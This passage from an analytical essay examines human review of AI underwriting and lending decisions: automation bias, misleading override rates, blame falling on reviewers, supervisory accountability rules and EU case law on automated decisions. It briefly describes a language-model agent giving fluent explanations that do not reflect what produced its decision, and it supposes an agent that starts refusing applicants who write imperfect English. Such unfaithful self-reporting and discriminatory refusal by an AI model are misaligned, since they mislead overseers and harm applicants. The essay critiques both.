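Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributes the bias to limited attention, which makes people especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about.

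Skipping the check on any one file can seem sensible. If 96% of an AI agent's recommendations are right, an underwriter has to review 25 files on average to find one mistake. After a few weeks of finding few mistakes, she will probably read less carefully.

A more accurate system can therefore make review worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can produce worse results overall. In an invented example, one system gets 10% of cases wrong and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors, leaving 3% of cases wrong. Another system gets only 4% wrong, but its reviewers catch 10% of the errors, leaving 3.6%. An insurer should therefore test the system and its reviewers together.

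A related problem is anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. An underwriter working without a draft has to ask what could go wrong at the bakery, but if she starts from the agent's draft, she is more likely to ask whether anything in it looks wrong. If the draft leaves out the old wiring, nothing in it will look wrong to her. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models add to this problem because their fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible.

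One remedy is to have the underwriter record her own view before she sees the recommendation. Green and Chen got their best results this way, but most of the improvement was already present in the participants' first estimates, which averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model's estimates. The participants had apparently learned from seeing its estimates for earlier loans. Recording a view first would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

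Time pressure makes this worse. Ben Green says people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and "a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). At Roy and Singh's estimate of 5 to 10 minutes per review, an underwriter could check 48 to 96 files in an eight-hour day. If her employer expects 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. In Chen and colleagues' data, loan officers contributed less during the busiest hours and around national holidays, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mental fatigue.

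Disagreeing is also more work than agreeing. The underwriter can approve the bakery with one click, but to reject the recommendation she might have to write a justification, work out a new price and explain the delay to the broker. Overriding the agent is also a bigger personal risk, because if she turns out to be wrong, the mistake is entirely hers.

Costello and colleagues' slider reduced this effort. Many of the lenders needed a Credit2B report to approve a loan. Moving the slider changed the recommended limit in the report, so a lender could disagree with the recommendation and still have the required report. An insurer could do something similar by requiring underwriters to give a short reason for every decision, including approvals.

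There is less evidence on lost skill. New underwriters learn on basic applications, which insurers are likely to automate first. In ten years, the people reviewing the agent's work might never have underwritten a simple bakery themselves. But Green and Chen's participants got better at the task by seeing the model's estimates, so working with a system might also teach people. There is little evidence for either effect over a whole career.

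Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value when they seemed to distrust the AI, for instance by asking borrowers for hard data it had already processed. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore replace errors from overtrust with errors from distrust.

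### Why the override rate proves so little

Firms often use the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, to show that their oversight works. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations to accept or refuse a small business, and 40 of them are wrong. A reviewer changes 10. Four of these were wrong, so she corrects them, but the other six were right and she spoils them. Her override rate is 1%, and the number of errors has gone up:

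40 − 4 + 6 = 42.

She isn't careless or unskilled. Ten files picked at random would have contained 0.4 errors on average, so she was ten times better than chance at spotting them. But 960 of the 1,000 recommendations were right, so she had many more chances to spoil a good decision than to correct a bad one. She reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her changes are corrections.

The table compares her with three other invented reviewers of the same recommendations.

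| Reviewer | Override rate | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Reviewer in the example | 1% | 4 | 6 | 42 |
| Changes few cases, mostly well | 1% | 9 | 1 | 32 |
| Changes many cases | 10% | 25 | 75 | 90 |

The two reviewers with a 1% override rate have opposite effects. The reviewer who changes the most cases also catches the most errors, but there are more than twice as many errors after her review as before it. A manager who saw only the override rates might well think she was the best of the four.

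Some errors cost more than others, so counting them isn't enough either. Suppose the reviewer in the example stopped four bad acceptances that would have cost the insurer $4,000 each, and wrongly refused six good businesses that would have brought in $500 each. The insurer saves $16,000 and forgoes $3,000, so it is $13,000 better off even though the number of errors rose. The six businesses are worse off, and they may never find out why they were refused.

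To judge how well its reviewers are doing, an insurer also has to check the recommendations they approved. In the example, 36 of the 40 errors are among the 990 recommendations that the reviewer approved. If other underwriters decided a random 200 of those files again, without seeing the agent's recommendation or her decision, they should find about seven errors. The insurer would probably learn more from this than from a year of override rates. It could also plant a few wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many she catches, provided that none of them can reach an applicant.

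### Reviews that take about a second

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping in insurance concerns claims. Cigna, an American health insurer, used software called PxDx to identify claims for its doctors to deny. The doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one.

Unlike applicants, these patients already have policies, but the division of labour is the same as in assisted underwriting.

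If the figure is accurate, the doctors can't have read the patients' records. A short review might be defensible if there was very little to read, such as when the software only checked whether a procedure was on a list of those covered for a given diagnosis. But then whoever wrote the list made the decision, and the doctor's approval added very little.

Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

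The courts have not settled the matter. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

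Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) lists two who remain. It also refers to a "putative class, if any", so the court had not yet allowed the two to represent other patients. Later that month, both sides asked to extend the deadlines. The 1.2-second figure is still an allegation, not a measurement of how claims reviewers usually work.

### The person who takes the blame

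Suppose the agent's summary leaves out the bakery's old wiring, and the underwriter approves the agent's recommendation after two minutes. The shop later burns down, and the insurer investigates. Because the log shows that a qualified underwriter reviewed and approved the case, the insurer could easily conclude that she made the mistake.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's version, the person closest to a system absorbs the blame for it despite having little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green and Chen use the idea to argue that developers of these systems should be accountable for how their design choices affect the final decision.

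The underwriter may be partly to blame. Her employer pays her to check recommendations, and if she had an hour for the bakery and spent two minutes on it, she should answer for that. Holding reviewers responsible may also encourage them to read more carefully, but only if they have the time and information to act on what they read. Threatening to discipline her wouldn't give her more time for each file if the insurer assigned her 200 that day.

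Reviewers can feel less responsible for a decision even as the firm gives them more responsibility for it. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which automated systems acted as a "moral buffer", making people feel less accountable for their actions. An underwriter might think of the recommendation as the AI's decision while her employer records it as hers, which leaves neither of them with much reason to look for errors.

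The "tracing" condition in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* helps to identify these cases. It requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. The bakery's underwriter could influence the outcome but may not have understood how the agent chose which facts to include. The engineer who wrote the agent's instructions understood that better but never saw the bakery's application.

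Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, the policies create a "false sense of security" and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. An agency might adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected because it expects a reviewer to catch the errors.

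Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Its justification would then need democratic review and approval.

Green was writing about governments, and private insurers have no direct equivalent of democratic approval, but they could easily apply his requirement for evidence. Before an insurer relied on underwriters to catch an AI agent's mistakes, it would have to test whether they do, at the speed and workload it planned to give them. If they caught only one error in ten, the insurer could reduce their workload, improve the AI agent or stop describing review as a safeguard.

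### When a reviewer adds something

Green's critics could fairly reply that some reviewers do improve decisions. Lenders in the study by Costello and colleagues reduced late payments, and loan officers in the study by Chen and colleagues increased profits. These results seem to differ from Green and Chen's mainly because the reviewers had different information. Green and Chen's participants saw only facts that the model had already used, so they could add little except their own interpretation of them. Professional lenders often know things about a borrower that are missing from the data.

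The results from the slider fit this explanation. The reduction in late payments came mostly from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had relatively little information about. For public companies, and for private ones on social media, lenders with the slider did about as well as those without it. Costello and colleagues also found that lenders moved further from the recommendation for customers they had recorded comments about, which suggests that they were using their own knowledge.

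However, lenders who used the working version of the slider had worse payment results with customers that several suppliers were competing for. Their total orders rose much more than the control group's, so they may have accepted the extra risk to win business, a goal that was not built into the model. A reviewer who disagrees with a recommendation might therefore have information that the system lacks, or she might have a different goal.

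Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Officers added more to profit when their notes contained "soft" information, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayments or why the business had been in a lawsuit. These effects were small, roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent. Officers contributed about 0.6 to 1 point less when there were signs of conflicting interests, such as a shared hometown or pressure to approve more loans. Private information did not fully protect the officers from the problems that Jansen and colleagues found in car lending.

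A reviewer without any private information can sometimes help if the system's reasoning contradicts itself. Wang and colleagues found that such contradictions helped evaluators disagree when they should. Lu, one of the three researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. The gains came from correcting a fairly small number of cases, and disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

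*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports similar results from a large Asian microloan company. The company's evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the borrower and an explanation from the machine. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, explanations did not improve accuracy, perhaps because participants had so little other information to compare them with.

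In underwriting, a reviewer is most likely to be useful if she can learn something the agent can't. She might phone the bakery's owner and find out that an electrician is replacing the wiring next week, or she might remember a claim from the previous tenant. She also needs to see the evidence behind the agent's conclusion. If the agent recommends a discount for a "recently updated building" but lists the wiring as original, she can spot the contradiction from the file alone.

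This kind of review costs more than a quick approval. At Roy and Singh's estimate of $50 to $60 an hour for an underwriter, a 30-minute meeting like those at the Chinese lender would cost $25 to $30. An insurer could easily justify that for a large commercial policy but might not want to pay it for every small shop. It could hold meetings only for cases where outside information is most likely to matter, such as new businesses with little data, and have underwriters recheck a random sample of the rest.

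## Who inside the firm answers for the decision?

It makes little sense to hold a reviewer accountable for an error they had no real chance of catching, but someone at the insurer still has to explain why it refused to cover a good bakery. Who that should be depends on who could have known about the problem and acted on it. The example below compares how the same bad refusal happens at two invented insurers that use the same software and differ only in whether a person sees the file.

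### One wrong refusal at two insurers

The bakery in Columbus is at 410 East Main Street. The flood lookup returns the record for 410 West Main Street, which is close to the river and scores 9 out of 10 for flood risk. The bakery's real score is 2. Both insurers refuse any shop that scores 7 or more.

The lookup also gives each address match a confidence level, and the bakery's is 72%. Both insurers set their agents to stop and have a person check the address if the level is below 60%, so the agents continue.

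At the assisted insurer, the AI agent recommends refusing to insure the bakery. An underwriter reads the summary for two minutes and agrees. She doesn't open the attached flood record, which has the wrong street name on it. At the autonomous insurer, the agent sends the refusal itself and nobody opens the file.

| Role | What they could have known | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Head of data, who chose the model and the lookup | How often the lookup finds the wrong address, from a test on known addresses | Many of these errors, if a better lookup was on sale |
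| Chief underwriting officer, who wrote the appetite rules | That a refusal based on one score depends on that score being right | Refusals on flood risk alone, by requiring a second source |
| Operations manager, who set the referral threshold | How many matches between 60% and 90% are wrong | Most of the wrong refusals, by setting the threshold at 90% |
| Risk committee, which approved deployment | Whether anyone had tested the threshold | The launch, until someone had |
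| Portfolio manager, who monitored results | Whether a sample of refused shops contained wrong addresses | Later refusals, but probably not the first few |
| Underwriter, at the assisted insurer only | That the flood record was for another street | This refusal |

The first five rows are the same at both insurers. Having an underwriter approve each case didn't relieve any of the managers of their part in the error. It added a sixth person who could have stopped the error, though only for this bakery.

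The chief underwriting officer has a good defence, because refusing shops in flood zones is sensible and she could reasonably expect the addresses to be right. The operations manager's defence is much weaker. If a third of the address matches scored between 60% and 90% were wrong, he could have found about 33 errors by checking 100 of them by hand before the launch. The risk committee could have asked him whether he had done so.

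Suppose each insurer receives 10,000 applications from shops in a year, and 300 of them produce a match in that range. A third of these matches, or 100, are for the wrong address, and in 40 cases the mistake puts a good shop over the flood limit. The autonomous insurer refuses all 40, while the assisted insurer refuses 30 if its underwriters catch a quarter of these errors.

Setting the threshold at 90% would send 300 more cases a year for an address check. At the earlier estimate of at most $10 per review, that would cost up to $3,000, or $75 for each wrong refusal if the reviewers caught all 40. They would probably do better than usual, since they would know from the referral exactly what to check.

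### From one file to a whole portfolio

At the assisted insurer, a named person is accountable for each case. A manager can ask the underwriter why she refused the bakery, and she can open the file and answer. At the autonomous insurer, the equivalent question is why the operations manager chose 60%, a figure he set for every shop months before the bakery applied.

Ordinary authority limits don't fit threshold changes very well. An underwriter has to refer a single bakery that is over her limit. An operations manager who lowers a threshold from 90% to 60% affects far more applicants, but may only have to edit a setting. An insurer could give him an authority limit too. For example, he could make changes that affect up to 50 applications a year, but need the chief underwriting officer's approval for anything larger. He could also write the equivalent of a file note, recording the evidence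 for the threshold, the number of errors he expects and the date when he will review it.

At some firms, nobody will have chosen the threshold. The software might have come with a default of 60% that nobody changed. Responsibility then falls mainly on the people who approved the launch without asking about the threshold. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, found a similar problem in 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

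Monitoring also has to change. The 40 wrong refusals won't show up in the autonomous insurer's claims figures, because refused shops never make a claim. If the insurer correctly refuses 2,000 shops a year, the extra 40 raise its refusal rate from 20% to 20.4%, which nobody would notice. But if the portfolio manager had someone recheck a random 200 of the 2,040 refusals, they should find about four wrong ones. Finding the same cause in each would point to the lookup.

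Firms seem to be weaker at monitoring and reviewing AI after launch than at testing it beforehand. A 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey on AI in British financial firms found that controls on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

Another possible control is an automatic stop. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group that brings together regulators and industry, discussed "predefined circuit breakers" for higher-risk uses of AI. An insurer might halt all automatic refusals if their number doubled in a week. That would work well if a bad update to the flood data wrongly showed half of Ohio as at risk of flooding, but it wouldn't catch a steady 40 refusals a year.

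Members of the consortium also warned of correlated failures within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ. In the example, both insurers bought the same lookup, so one could refuse the bakery and the other could then refuse it for the same reason.

The portfolio view has one advantage. Once someone at the autonomous insurer discovers the error, a single search of the log should find every refusal based on a doubtful address, and one change to the threshold prevents more of them. If the assisted insurer's 40 cases a year were spread among 20 underwriters, each would see about two, too few to notice a pattern. The assisted insurer could run the same search if it kept the same log, but it would also have to work out which underwriters relied on the flood score and which had other reasons.

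The insurer whose underwriter is assisted by AI is also more likely to end its investigation with her. That leaves her in the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. If nobody asks who chose the 60% figure, the decision on the next bakery with an ambiguous address will still depend on a reviewer opening an attachment.

### What supervisors say

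Financial supervisors have mostly assigned accountability in the same way for assisted and autonomous systems, but they differ on whether to name a person.

In the United States, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin is a template that applies in a state only when that state's insurance department issues a version of it. NAIC describes it as covering decisions "made or supported" by AI and other advanced technologies, so both insurers in the example would fall under it. Each would need a written programme for governing its AI systems. Responsibility for that programme should be "vested in senior management accountable to the board" or to one of its committees, according to *NAIC AI Model Bulletin Guides Ethical AI Use in Insurance Industry*.

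The bulletin leaves insurers to decide which senior managers those are, and it doesn't replace existing insurance law. In Wisconsin's version, for instance, set out in Wisconsin OCI's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the insurance commissioner expects decisions insurers make using AI to comply with all applicable federal and state laws.

Twelve states adopted the bulletin within a few months, but adoption then slowed. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* later counted 24, and the latest figure is 25, from Lumenova AI (2026), which sells AI governance software. Counts can differ slightly depending on whether they include the District of Columbia and states that issued their own rules instead.

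The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA)'s *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (August 2025) addresses national supervisors, not insurers, and takes a risk-based and proportionate approach. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) explains that the opinion creates no new rules but interprets existing ones for AI. One of these is Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers' finances and governance, which makes an insurer's board or equivalent body ultimately responsible for complying with it. A board can let an operations manager choose a threshold or an agent refuse a bakery, but it keeps that responsibility.

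The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a similar position in its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), which cover technologies that "assist or replace" human decision-making. Under these principles, an appropriate internal authority should approve the use of such a system, and the firm is accountable for it whether it built the system or bought it. The principles are not binding. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority proposed more detailed guidelines on AI risk, including oversight by boards and senior management.

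Britain goes furthest in naming individuals. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime dates from 2016. According to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime's purpose is to uphold individual accountability after the financial crisis damaged confidence in regulation. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager, but only if it shows that they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

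If the two insurers were British, the senior manager in charge of underwriting at each would therefore be answerable for the decision, although she never saw the bakery's application. One wrong refusal might not break any requirement, but a pattern of 40 that nobody was looking for is more likely to. The regulator would then ask what she had done to prevent it. At the assisted insurer, she might point to trained underwriters with enough time for each file, and to tests showing that they catch mistakes. At the autonomous insurer, she would need test results for the threshold and rechecks of refused cases.

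| Supervisor | Who is accountable | Does automation change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC | The insurer, through senior managers accountable to the board | No. The bulletin covers decisions that AI makes and decisions it supports |
| EIOPA | The insurer, with ultimate responsibility on its board | No. Existing law applies, with controls in proportion to the risk |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | The firm, with approval by an internal authority | No. The principles cover systems that assist or replace people |
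| FCA | The firm, and the senior manager for the area concerned | No, but the steps that count as reasonable probably do change |

### How much is enough for a British senior manager?

The AI vendor Aveni (2026) reports that David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers.

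In January 2026 the Committee called on the FCA to publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) quotes the Committee's complaint that the existing approach gives firms "little practical clarity". The Committee also saw a particular difficulty with opaque models. Senior managers have to be able to show that they understood and controlled what happened in their area, and RPC's *AI in financial services* notes that this is hard when nobody can explain a system's decisions.

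In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a report by Sheldon Mills on how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* lists the review's five levels of autonomy, which have the same names as Feng and colleagues' five roles, from operator to observer. The assisted insurer's underwriter is an approver, while the autonomous insurer has only observers, and only if someone is monitoring the results. The review left the senior managers' regime unchanged, although a law firm's article on Mondaq, *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026), expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

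The main clarification so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice published on 19 October 2026. Good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help where they need it, and human oversight that is meaningful rather than box-ticking. In a speech published the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's Jessica Rusu described senior managers as personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's summary.

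These are examples rather than the standard the Committee asked for. They create no new requirements, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) adds that they don't replace a firm's own judgement of what is proportionate. A month later, the lawyer David Rundle complained that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The article's headline refers to a "senior management accountability gap".

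The FCA has a reasonable case for avoiding detailed rules. An insurer that uses AI to summarise emails doesn't need the same controls as one that lets it refuse applicants, and any fixed rule could soon be out of date. Many firms also like the flexibility. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), most participating banks and insurers saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

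But the lack of detail is a bigger problem for the autonomous insurer. Its senior manager can't tell from the examples whether rechecking 20 refusals a year would be enough or whether it would take 200, and might find out only when the FCA investigates. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will expect more of firms as they give AI more autonomy. It also advises firms to be ready to say who oversees each model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. At either insurer in the example, the portfolio manager might oversee the model and the senior manager for underwriting might be accountable for its deployment.

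So far, firms have few highly autonomous AI agents to answer for. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire in the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. These figures cover only agents, so many more firms could already be letting rules engines or scorecards decide cases alone.

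Regulators may not be able to rely on case-by-case review for much longer. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables thought that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. That approach would suit the operations manager's kind of decision better than the underwriter's, but it would require different skills. Mondaq's *AI Governance* reports a speech in which Kate Jones, who runs a forum of British digital regulators, warned that people who can do a task themselves can't necessarily supervise an AI doing it. For example, an excellent underwriter might not know how to test an address-matching threshold.

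### Could nobody be responsible?

Some philosophers have doubted that someone can always be held responsible for a machine's decision. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Nobody then has enough control to be responsible in the traditional sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

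The bakery's refusal doesn't fall into this gap, because somebody chose the 60% figure or left it in place, and an afternoon of testing would have shown that it was too low.

A harder case would be an agent told to refuse shops that are "unlikely to be profitable". Suppose that after an update it starts refusing owners who write in imperfect English. No rule mentions language, and the insurer's testers didn't think to check for this. Matthias could reasonably argue that nobody at the insurer controlled that error. Many commercial language models don't keep learning from the cases they handle and change only when someone installs a new version, but their behaviour can still be hard to predict.

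Still, the managers could have predicted that an agent with so much discretion would make mistakes nobody had listed. They could have limited it to recommending refusals, or had someone read a sample of its refusals each week. If they did neither, they are responsible for taking the risk, even though they didn't foresee the form it took.

Matthias could reply that this only moves the problem, because the agent might have refused those owners even if the managers had taken every sensible precaution. Blaming any of the managers would then be unfair, even though the insurer had treated the owners wrongly. The insurer can still make someone accountable for explaining the refusals and putting them right, without claiming that this person foresaw the error.

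Dennis Thompson described a different obstacle, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. This fits the bakery case much better. The operations manager can say that he expected underwriters to catch bad addresses, the underwriter that she expected a warning if the address was doubtful, and the risk committee that it relied on both of them.

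Thompson rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, and he also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible and no one in particular. He asked instead whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. The table of six roles covers roughly the same questions. By this standard, the operations manager's ignorance is a poor excuse, because he could have run a small test to find out. The underwriter's excuse depends on how many other files she had to read that day.

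The British regime starts with a senior manager, as does the top-down answer that Thompson rejected. But it is closer to his own view, because she isn't automatically guilty of everything that happens in her area; it must be shown that she failed to take reasonable steps.

The opposing view is that a firm can prevent most gaps in accountability by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* recommends settling in advance what an agent may do, who owns the process, where a person must approve and when to escalate a problem. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation" in a November 2026 speech that Legal 500 summarises, but argued that delegating to agents whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem. Insurers have always answered for underwriters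 whose judgement they couldn't fully predict.

A human underwriter who carelessly refuses to insure a bakery can explain her decision, accept some of the blame and lose her job. An AI agent can't bear any consequences, so when an insurer gives it her authority, the people who granted that authority have to take on her share of the accountability.

Assigning responsibility in advance can also create a scapegoat. An insurer could name a junior "AI owner" who has no budget for testing and no power to switch the agent off, and then blame that person for the 40 refusals. The assignment is fair only if the owner has the information to notice a problem, the time to look for one and the authority to stop the system.

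The case for assigning responsibility in advance is the strongest of the three accounts for an insurer that chose to let an agent refuse applicants. The insurer could have limited the agent to recommendations, as the assisted insurer did, so the agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse having no one in charge. Thompson's account is more useful after an error, when the insurer has to work out which of several people should have acted differently. Matthias's gap remains for errors that competent people tested for and still missed, but that doesn't cover an insurer that never checked its address matches.

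## What are applicants owed when a machine refuses or prices them?

The owner of the bakery in Columbus that lost its cover because of another building's flood record may never find out why. What the insurer owes her depends on the law where she applied, regardless of who inside the insurer is accountable for the decision.

An applicant would want to know the reasons for the decision, have a person review it, and be able to challenge it. Some laws grant these rights only when a machine made the decision, while others, including almost all discrimination law, apply whether a person or a machine decides. In the United States, most of the protection comes from laws that apply to both, although debates about AI tend to focus on the rules about automation.

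Who is applying also matters. Data-protection law in the EU and Britain protects people, not companies, so it will help the bakery's owner if she applies for a personal loan or life insurance, but it won't help the bakery if she has incorporated it. American credit law is broader, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers business as well as consumer credit, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* points out. But ECOA doesn't cover insurance, so an Ohio bank that refused the bakery a loan would owe it reasons, while the insurer that refused it fire cover might owe it none.

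### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The regulation cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

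A price can have a significant effect too. Guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of a price so high that it effectively shuts someone out. An automated offer of life insurance at five times the usual premium could therefore fall under Article 22, even though the insurer accepted the applicant.

Article 22 allows these decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
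- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A contract isn't enough when the decision uses health data, which most life insurers need. The insurer must then rely on explicit consent or on a law that serves a substantial public interest.

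Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant complains. Article 22 entitles a refused applicant to have a person review the decision, but that person may refuse again.

### When a score counts as the decision

An obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to put a person at the end of the process. The CJEU considered a version of this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

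A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

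A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, and Article 22 applied to the agency that produced it.

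The CJEU rejected the argument that scoring was only a preparatory step, because accepting it would have left the applicant with nobody to ask about the score. The agency could have declined to explain the score by saying it made no decision. Even if the lender had made a decision, it generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

This ruling undermines the defence that a person formally made the decision, because the court looked at what determined the outcome and gave little weight to who issued the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads it as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but follow the score in almost every case. Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision at all, and notes that the ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding. On either reading, a lender whose staff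 often approve people with low scores has a much better defence than one whose staff almost never do.

The overall override rate won't show which kind of lender a bank is. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, and 1,000 of the applicants score below its cut-off. Loan officers review every file, approving 20 of the low scorers and refusing 480 of the other 9,000 applicants, so they depart from the score in 500 cases, or 5%. A low score still led to a refusal in 980 of 1,000 cases, or 98%, which is very close to what the Wiesbaden court described, even though the bank might present the 5% as evidence of independent judgement.

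The bank could reply that its officers would have refused nearly all of those people anyway, since an accurate score and a good loan officer should often agree. It could test this by giving officers a sample of the same files with the score removed. If they still refused 95%, the score would have changed few decisions. If they refused 70%, the bank would struggle to deny that it drew strongly on the score.

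The ruling applies less clearly to a firm that builds its own model. The gap in protection arose because the agency and the lender were separate, whereas an insurer that runs its own agent controls both the score and the decision. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on that separation, so an insurer whose underwriters approve nearly every refusal its agent recommends would take a considerable risk by assuming that Article 22 doesn't apply.

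### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy over the rest. The information it disclosed couldn't explain the refusal, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

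The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible however complex the system was, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough.

For credit profiles like this one, the CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell the owner that it refused her at a monthly income of €2,400 and would have approved her at €2,700. If she actually earns €2,900, she knows to dispute the income figure. This kind of explanation would also have exposed the bakery's flood error, because the owner would have seen a score of 9 for a shop that is nowhere near the river.

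It is difficult to establish what a language-model agent "actually applied", because it can write a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect what produced its recommendation. A lender that copied this explanation into a letter would be giving a clear but possibly false account. A better method is to run the case again with one fact changed. The lender would need to run each version several times, because tests by Dsouza and colleagues suggest that many of these systems' errors are random. If the agent refused the owner in ten out of ten runs at €2,400 and approved her in nine out of ten at €2,700, her income probably explains the refusal. If it refused her in six out of ten runs on identical data, the refusal was partly due to chance.

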